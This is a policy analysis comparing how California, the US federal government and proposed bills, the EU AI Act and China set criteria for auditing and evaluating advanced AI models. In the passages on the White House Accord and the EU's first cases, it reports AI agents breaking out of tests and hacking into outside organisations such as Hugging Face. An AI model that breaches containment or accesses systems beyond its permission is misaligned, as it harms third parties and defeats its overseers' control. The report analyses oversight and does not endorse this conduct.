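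SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards cover how to gather and document evidence, but not what a careful AI developer should do. Californian business groups opposing a bill on AI auditors called the field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standard procedures. They had an interest in resisting audits, but they were largely right about this. The first auditors in Illinois will probably establish much of the accepted practice.

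### The standards that California dropped

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the version that the Assembly committee considered that July, a new state commission would have written safety standards for AI systems. Its seven members would have included people from AI businesses, an academic, a workers' representative and the Attorney General.

The commission would have published a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether a system met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that did substantially better. The advanced standard would have had to address whether a model's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. Independent evaluators would have applied both standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because it separated setting the standards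 from applying them.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's analysis suggested addressing this by having working groups draft standards for the commission. The Chamber's stronger objection was that the bill did not specify whether the standards were advice or something closer to binding rules, or whether the commission had to consult the public before adopting them. A developer may have little choice but to follow a "voluntary" standard if courts and customers treat it as the measure of reasonable care, so the people who write it should face the same checks as other regulators.

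The final law has no commission and neither kind of standard. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating evaluators, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons such as misrepresentation, poor record-keeping or lapses in cybersecurity.

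Applicants for designation as evaluators now supply the criteria for judging AI models. Each must tell the agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The state can therefore see an applicant's methods when deciding whether to designate it, but no public body has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Two IVOs could meet every criterion and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model. For example, they might count cheating differently, a choice that greatly changed METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that knew their methods could guess which one would judge its model more favorably and hire that one.

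Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods, which may discourage the worst of this. The first summaries are not due until at least 12 months after designation, and IVOs can redact them to protect trade secrets or security. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. These groups may agree on common methods, but the law does not require IVOs to adopt their recommendations.

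### What a Californian audit is worth in court

No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The main legal benefit comes in lawsuits over harm caused by AI, where the fact that someone performed an audit according to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

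If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sued the developer, the developer could present an IVO's audit as evidence that it took care. The hospital could respond that the audit did not cover cyberattacks, and it might still win. Because the clause refers to the fact of an audit and not to its result, the hospital could presumably also cite as evidence an audit containing a warning that the developer ignored. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make the developer liable.

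It is less clear which audits the clause covers. When the committee proposed it, the commission was still in the bill, and the clause referred to a standard "published" under the law. The final text replaces "published" with "identified" and no longer requires the agency to publish safety standards for models. The agency has to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria for evaluators, and the working groups are supposed to help identify more. A court may have to decide whether an IVO's own method counts as "identified" once the agency has seen it in an application and approved the applicant. If it does, an evaluator can write the standard that helps its client in court. Otherwise, few audits may qualify until the agency identifies some standards.

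The law also does not clearly separate auditing a company from evaluating a model. It defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law, but it defines an IVO by its skill in assessing the risks of AI systems. An IVO need not carry out compliance audits to register, so an organisation that only tests models could become one, and lawyers could argue about whether its tests count as an "audit".

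On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the law includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. These standards can help a developer find a respectable auditor, but they concern the auditor's conduct and don't specify how safe a model has to be. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and she called the two laws a small step towards one. OpenAI welcomed both laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement. Some bills before Congress would displace state laws like these.

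### An accord about controls that work "as intended"

President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It imposes no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board read the results.

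The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces. The company decides what is intended. If it designs a filter to stop nine in ten requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can confirm that it is operating as intended without asking whether one in ten is too many to let through.

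One commitment comes closer to a criterion for the models themselves. The companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This also depends on what the company intends, but it still rules out some behavior. OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that year, and no company could plausibly claim that it intended this.

According to an article in the National Law Review, the Accord does not specify auditors' qualifications or test methods, require results to be published or set any penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor. Leaving out a common auditor may have helped the parties to agree. Eastland's (2026) *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed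 to review models, many of which have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

The signatories are to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Like the coal producers of 1935, they write rules for their own industry, but unlike those producers, they cannot bind their competitors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that joint standard-setting could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

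Some of the criticism has come from firms that sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could both honour the Accord even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's, because the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. An assessor might have helped to design the controls it is checking, or might agree to leave the main risks out of its review. Desai runs Schellman, which provides the kind of AI assurance she recommends, as a note above her article discloses. Her recommendations include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which Schellman already has.

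Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, acknowledges the commercial motive. Its summary argues that a credible market protects the public, as well as careful auditors who face cheaper rivals. The National Law Review article identifies the same gaps, so the argument does not depend on who makes it. The firms' interest matters more in setting auditors' qualifications, because rules modelled on financial auditing could exclude small technical organisations that know how to test a dangerous model but have never audited a company's controls. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

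The companies and the administration have since agreed on some dates. On 3 December 2026, members of the federal AI task force met the signatories, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones the White House announced. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards it is supposed to check are due.

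## Who would decide under the federal AI bills before Congress?

The White House Accord lets each company decide what its safety controls should achieve. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would set that goal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a licensed evaluator would decide how heavily to weigh a catastrophe. Of two rival proposals, one would let a federal judge stop a model, and the other would in effect give that power to an intelligence agency.

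### Who does what under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Its definition of catastrophic risk resembles California's and uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage.

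A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the evaluators, which both the bill and California's SB 813 call IVOs. Under both bills, applicants for a licence would propose their own metrics and methods, but the under secretary would have to find every element of a plan adequate to ensure that the models an IVO assesses reach the acceptable level.

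The bill also requires two separate checks on a very large developer. In an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, an outside auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with its own framework. The IVO separately assesses whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. For example, if a framework allows a release whenever the company's safety chief considers the risk acceptable, the auditor will pass the company as long as the chief signed the approval. The IVO can report that requiring only the chief's approval does too little to protect against biological weapons.

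The auditor gives its report to the developer, which sends officials a redacted copy. An IVO must send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has another week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

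A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or missing a report. These penalties don't apply to failing the benefits test. A developer also doesn't need an IVO's approval to release a model, so the bill mostly avoids the problem in *Alpine*, where a private body could have put a company out of business before any public review. But a model whose risks outweigh its benefits could stay on sale unless the danger became imminent. The under secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow officials to order fixes, though the phrase may refer only to corrections by IVOs.

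### The price of 10,000 deaths

Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths a year, although almost every year would have none. Suppose everyone also agrees that the model produces $300 million a year in benefits.

To compare deaths with dollars, the IVO could use the value that US agencies place on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's value for 2023 was about $13 million. Such values reflect what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At $13 million per death, the risk costs $130 million a year, which is less than the benefits.

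A second IVO might accept all of this but count each death in a catastrophe as three ordinary deaths. A third might count all deaths equally but put the chance of an attack at 0.3 percent.

| | Yearly chance | Expected deaths | Weight on each death | Cost of the risk | Against $300 million in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IVO | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | $130 million | Benefits outweigh risk |
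| Second IVO | 0.1% | 10 | 3 | $390 million | Risk outweighs benefits |
| Third IVO | 0.3% | 30 | 1 | $390 million | Risk outweighs benefits |

The first and third IVOs disagree about a fact, so better evidence might bring them closer. The first and second agree on every fact but make different value judgements, so testing the model again would not help. The second could argue that an attack killing 10,000 people at once would overwhelm hospitals and frighten a whole country, and that a price based on small everyday risks leaves this out. The first could reply that someone who dies in an attack has lost no more than someone who dies in a car crash, and that the extra money spent on preventing attacks might have saved more people on the roads.

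The bill requires IVOs to consider the "probability and magnitude" of the benefits and risks, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. A developer chooses which licensed IVO to hire, so it could choose one whose weighting favors it. The under secretary, whom Congress can question, could prevent this by setting one weighting for all IVOs in the minimum requirements for assessments. After *Loper Bright*, courts would still interpret Congress's definition for themselves, though they might give the under secretary some latitude on how to compare benefits and risks.

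Another weakness of the definition is that it compares a model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk. Suppose a $5 million filter would halve the risk in the first IVO's calculation, preventing five expected deaths a year, worth $65 million at the official price. Read literally, the bill's definition doesn't require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk without it, even though leaving it out seems indefensible. The test also becomes weaker as models become more useful. A model worth $65 billion a year could cause up to 5,000 expected deaths a year before the risk outweighed the benefits. The under secretary could fix much of this by requiring IVOs to check whether each affordable safeguard is in place.

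### When an IVO loses its licence

The under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" the acceptable level, even if the IVO was not careless. To keep its licence, the IVO must show that it reported the relevant flaw and recommended adequate fixes. It must also show that the failure happened because the developer did not make those fixes, and not because of any deficiency in the IVO's work.

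For example, an IVO might warn that a model's filter misses dangerous requests in Korean and recommend a better filter. If the developer does nothing and the model turns out to fall below the acceptable level for that reason, the IVO keeps its licence. The IVO loses its licence if it tested the filter only in English and passed the model.

This gives IVOs a reason to be strict with the companies that hire them, but also to recommend every fix they can think of, since any one fix might later save the licence. With so many recommendations, a developer may struggle to tell which ones matter.

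It would often be hard to tell whether a verified model had failed. A model with a 0.1 percent yearly risk could contribute to a disaster in its first month even if the IVO had estimated the risk correctly. A model ten times as dangerous would have about a 95 percent chance of going five years without one. The under secretary would therefore usually have to redo the IVO's assessment, with advice from expert panels, and might be reluctant to admit that a plan the office had approved was inadequate. If there were only two or three IVOs, revoking one licence could leave developers without an evaluator.

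The under secretary must also revoke a licence if new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete. That could happen often, because ExploitBench stopped being useful within months, so applicants must explain in their plans how they will keep their methods up to date.

### Emergency orders

An IVO that concludes a model falls below the acceptable level and poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can reject the IVO's conclusion or act without a referral. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement.

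The secretary starts with a provisional order, which can suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days after receiving the order to request a hearing, where the secretary must show "adequate evidence". The secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, which is due within 30 days of the request.

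A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer waits until the tenth day to request a hearing and the secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. The secretary can't restart the clock with another provisional order based on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew it. Violating an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to up to ten years in prison.

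Until the secretary issues a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. A federal court in Washington, D.C. can then overturn the final order only if it is unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under *Baltimore Gas*, the court would probably give considerable deference to the secretary's predictions about a new technology.

The definition of an emergency could let the secretary suspend a model that the first IVO had just passed. A catastrophic risk is any "foreseeable and material" risk of a large enough disaster, and it is imminent if it is "present or impending". A 0.1 percent yearly chance of 10,000 deaths exists today, so it is arguably "present", and the emergency test doesn't take benefits into account. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, since Congress presumably wants emergencies to be rare.

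The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if the secretary has published methods for one, which the bill does not require. A secretary who wanted more freedom could therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing methods, which would make the order harder for a developer or a court to check.

### A judge or an intelligence agency

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. No federal agency could suspend a model itself. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

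The draft uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could produce opposite results from the same evidence. Suppose the Commerce Department believes that a model could help terrorists make a virus, and the developer's experts reply that the test was unrealistic. If both views are reasonable, the secretary would prevail under the FRONTIER Act, because the judge asks only whether the secretary's finding was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would presumably have to be convinced that the danger was real before the model was stopped.

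Anthropic would be subject to this law and would benefit from the extra court step, but there is still a good public reason for it. The commerce secretary works for the president and might suspend a company's model for political reasons, whereas a federal judge is appointed for life. The disadvantages are that the judge may know no virology and that going to court causes delay, although federal courts can issue temporary orders within days.

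The American AI Security Act would require the government to review certain AI models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing or substantially changing it. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

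Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where a realistic test may depend on secret knowledge of what attackers can do. It is weaker for biology, which is not the NSA's speciality. The public could also do little to check an agency whose evidence was classified.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks in the laboratory, so a similar test would leave only four days of the longest review to recruit people and analyse the results. If the agency had too few staff, it could miss the deadline for more models than it ruled on.

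| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer or model | IVO that the developer hires | Registered outside evaluator | NSA |
| Whose finding can stop a model | Commerce secretary's | Federal judge's | NSA's, before release |
| What happens if nobody decides | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Release waits up to 60 days, then may go ahead |
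| Status in early December 2026 | In committee, with a revision under way | Private draft | In committee |

### Supporters, critics and the states

Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". It is hard to accept that the rules would be clear while two licensed evaluators could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it passes.

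Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes the bill's competitive market for evaluators and warns that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to control them. A market might add expertise faster than a government agency could hire it. But IVOs would also compete for business from the companies they judge, so how strictly they judged would depend largely on whether they believed the under secretary would revoke a licence.

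The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks the bill improves on a draft from June. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Employees could use the confidential channel the bill gives the public for reporting safety incidents, but nothing in the bill stops the company from firing them for it. This omission is serious because regulators would rely on insiders to reveal what a developer had kept from its evaluators.

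ARI also objects to the bill's effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that companies need one consistent approach because states may define AI products differently. Alan Butler, of the privacy group EPIC, answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which could also give companies a common standard.

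Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state required audits every three months but let anyone perform them, its audits would be more frequent than the federal ones but possibly worse. Unless the revised bill names someone to compare them, a court would have to.

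### What the new Congress changes

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan's revised text had still not appeared late that month, so the bill is unlikely to pass this year. If the bills die, Trahan or someone else would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, and Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce theirs. The deadline does not affect Anthropic's draft, which still needs a member of Congress to introduce it.

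Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan will therefore be in the majority and Obernolte will not, so her version, which spares stronger state laws, is the more likely starting point. Democrats will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The American AI Security Act may face particular resistance from President Trump, whose June executive order offered voluntary testing and expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

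House Democrats also disagree about which official should be able to stop a model. Ted Lieu, who joins their leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing and audits and opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that another of his bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's emergency orders. If Congress wanted to pass both bills, it would have to decide which department's order would apply.

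## How do the European Union and China divide the work for AI models?

In the European Union, the European Commission has had the power to stop a dangerous model since August 2026. EU law lets developers choose how much risk they will accept and gives the regulator strong powers to question their choice. In China, the internet regulator decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public. The national standard sets exact pass marks, but each company writes its own test questions.

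### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

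The Act doesn't define how much of any of these risks is too much. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 don't either, because they are mostly about which companies the rules cover. For example, a company that retrains someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the law, which the Court of Justice can reject.

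Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and developers, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the most advanced models. The Commission and a board of member states then assessed the Code as adequate. The Commission also checks harmonised standards for high-risk systems, but others draft those standards, whereas the Commission chose the Code's lead drafters itself.

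The Code itself needs interpreting. One of its safety commitments concerns who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains what that commitment means and includes a checklist for developers.

### What following the Code is worth

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The European Commission describes the Code as a way for developers to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Signatories can expect easier treatment, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and the Act requires it to consider their commitments when it sets a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta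 refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The safety chapter lets the developer set the most important criterion. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories develop their own criteria for accepting systemic risk. Before releasing a model, they must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, explains that the developer compares each risk with tiers it fixed in advance. The developer must leave a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for people who get round its safeguards.

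As under California's SB 53, developers can set different limits. One could refuse to release a model that makes beginners more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task, while another sets its limit at three times. But the Commission can tell the second developer that its limit is too lax to satisfy the Act. The Commission has published no limit of its own, so it would have to defend that conclusion in court using the Act's general wording.

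The Code goes further than the US state laws on outside testing, because signatories must have independent evaluators test the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exceptions. One applies if the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply, partly by comparing benchmark scores. The other applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, for instance with a public call, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

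The developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies. The "similarly safe" exception is riskier because benchmark scores can change greatly with the software around a model, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. Two models with similar scores may also differ in a dangerous skill that the benchmark didn't measure.

### From a warning to a fine

The Act gives some outside scientists a formal way to raise concerns about the model with the laxer limit. The European Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in universities, and the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require them to be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission doesn't have to act on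 it.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how this works. Testers may get the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers were doing.

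When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or skill, but it does not choose or pay the expert, unlike a developer that hires an IVO under the FRONTIER Act.

Article 93 then lets the Commission require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

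In urgent cases, the regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Some requests covered security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published required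 summaries of their training data. Checking whether a company has published a summary is much easier than checking whether it has reduced a risk enough.

Harder cases arose that summer, when AI agents broke out of tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Office then sent formal questions, with help from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered, among other things, every instance in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since.

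ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission's questions by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January, but the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

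Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Act would apply once a model escaped its test and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The obvious difficulty with that reading is that breaking into another company's computers does not put a model on sale. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the model is already on the market, the developer's duty to assess those risks arguably extends to its own tests. The Court of Justice would have the final say.

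The Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a news service, that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaigners and researchers complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building secure test environments of its own, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

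### One institution with several jobs

The European Commission wrote the guidelines, chose the Code's lead drafters and approved the Code. It would also investigate a developer accused of breaking the Act and decide the fine. In *Martin*, CF&I complained that the Labor Secretary could define the offence it was accused of, but a separate review commission found the facts. Under the AI Act, no separate body finds the facts until the developer goes to court.

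Defenders of the system answer that the courts provide the independence that matters. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Menarini* (2011), where an Italian competition regulator had fined a drug company €6 million. The court held that a regulator may both investigate and punish if independent judges can re-examine the whole decision. Under the AI Act, the EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They do not always side with the Commission. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over discounts to computer makers. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because of errors in the economic analysis, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

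Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The regulation provides only for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence, whereas a company accused of breaking competition law can ask for an oral hearing. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention but has no right to see the scientific panel's internal papers, so it might never learn that some panel members doubted the test used against it.

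The defence is persuasive for fines, because a developer that wins in court gets its money back, even if it has to wait as long as Intel did. It is less persuasive for an order to withdraw a model. Going to court does not automatically suspend the order. A judge can suspend it, but a developer that is refused a suspension might win years later, when nobody wants the model any more. The Commission could reduce the problem by having officials who did not work on the investigation review its evidence, and by letting the developer question the experts who ran the tests.

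Court review also does little to correct the opposite mistake. If the Commission wrongly decides that a dangerous model complies, the developer has no reason to sue.

### China's pass marks

In China, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The government's interim measures of 2023 require a safety assessment first. Like the EU's rules, they exempt models that a company is still developing and has not offered to the public.

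A Chinese committee on cybersecurity standards drafted the test requirements, which became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks, including content that incites people to overthrow the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company can run the tests itself or hire a contractor.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
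|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

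A company therefore knows its target before it starts, and anyone who has the graded answers can check the arithmetic. The last two tests also complement each other, because a model could pass the first by refusing every question but would then fail the second, which includes questions on sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history. Neither the Act nor the Code gives European developers comparable figures.

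However, the pass mark for answers counts every failure equally. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass, whether they are mildly rude or explain how to hurt someone. It can also pass while failing every question on one risk. The company must draw its sample from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and some of the 31 risks need only 20 questions each. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on such a risk. If the model got all ten wrong and everything else right, it would score 99 percent.

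Chance also affects whether a model passes. The standard compares the score directly with 90 percent and requires no margin of error. With a large question bank, a model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time has about a one in six chance of passing. If the company drew three separate samples and reported the best, that model would pass more than 40 percent of the time.

The figures also depend on decisions the standard leaves to people. The company writes the question bank, so it can choose easier questions, and someone has to decide whether an answer about a disputed territory, for example, is acceptable. The 31 risks mainly concern what a service tells the public and do not include help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The same committee discussed both dangers in a 2025 governance framework, but that document is not binding and has no pass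 marks.

Reaching the pass marks does not guarantee registration. The company sends its assessment, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can put their own questions to the model before the national office decides. A company that scored 97 percent on its own questions could fail on questions it has never seen. The officials' questions make it harder to cheat, but they are also a second, unpublished test.

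### Who can object

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Developer's own risk limit, under the Act and the Code | Pass marks in the national standard |
| Test method | Developer or outside evaluator | Sample sizes in the standard, questions from the company |
| Finding | Developer or evaluator, and the Commission if it tests the model | Company or contractor, and officials if they test the model |
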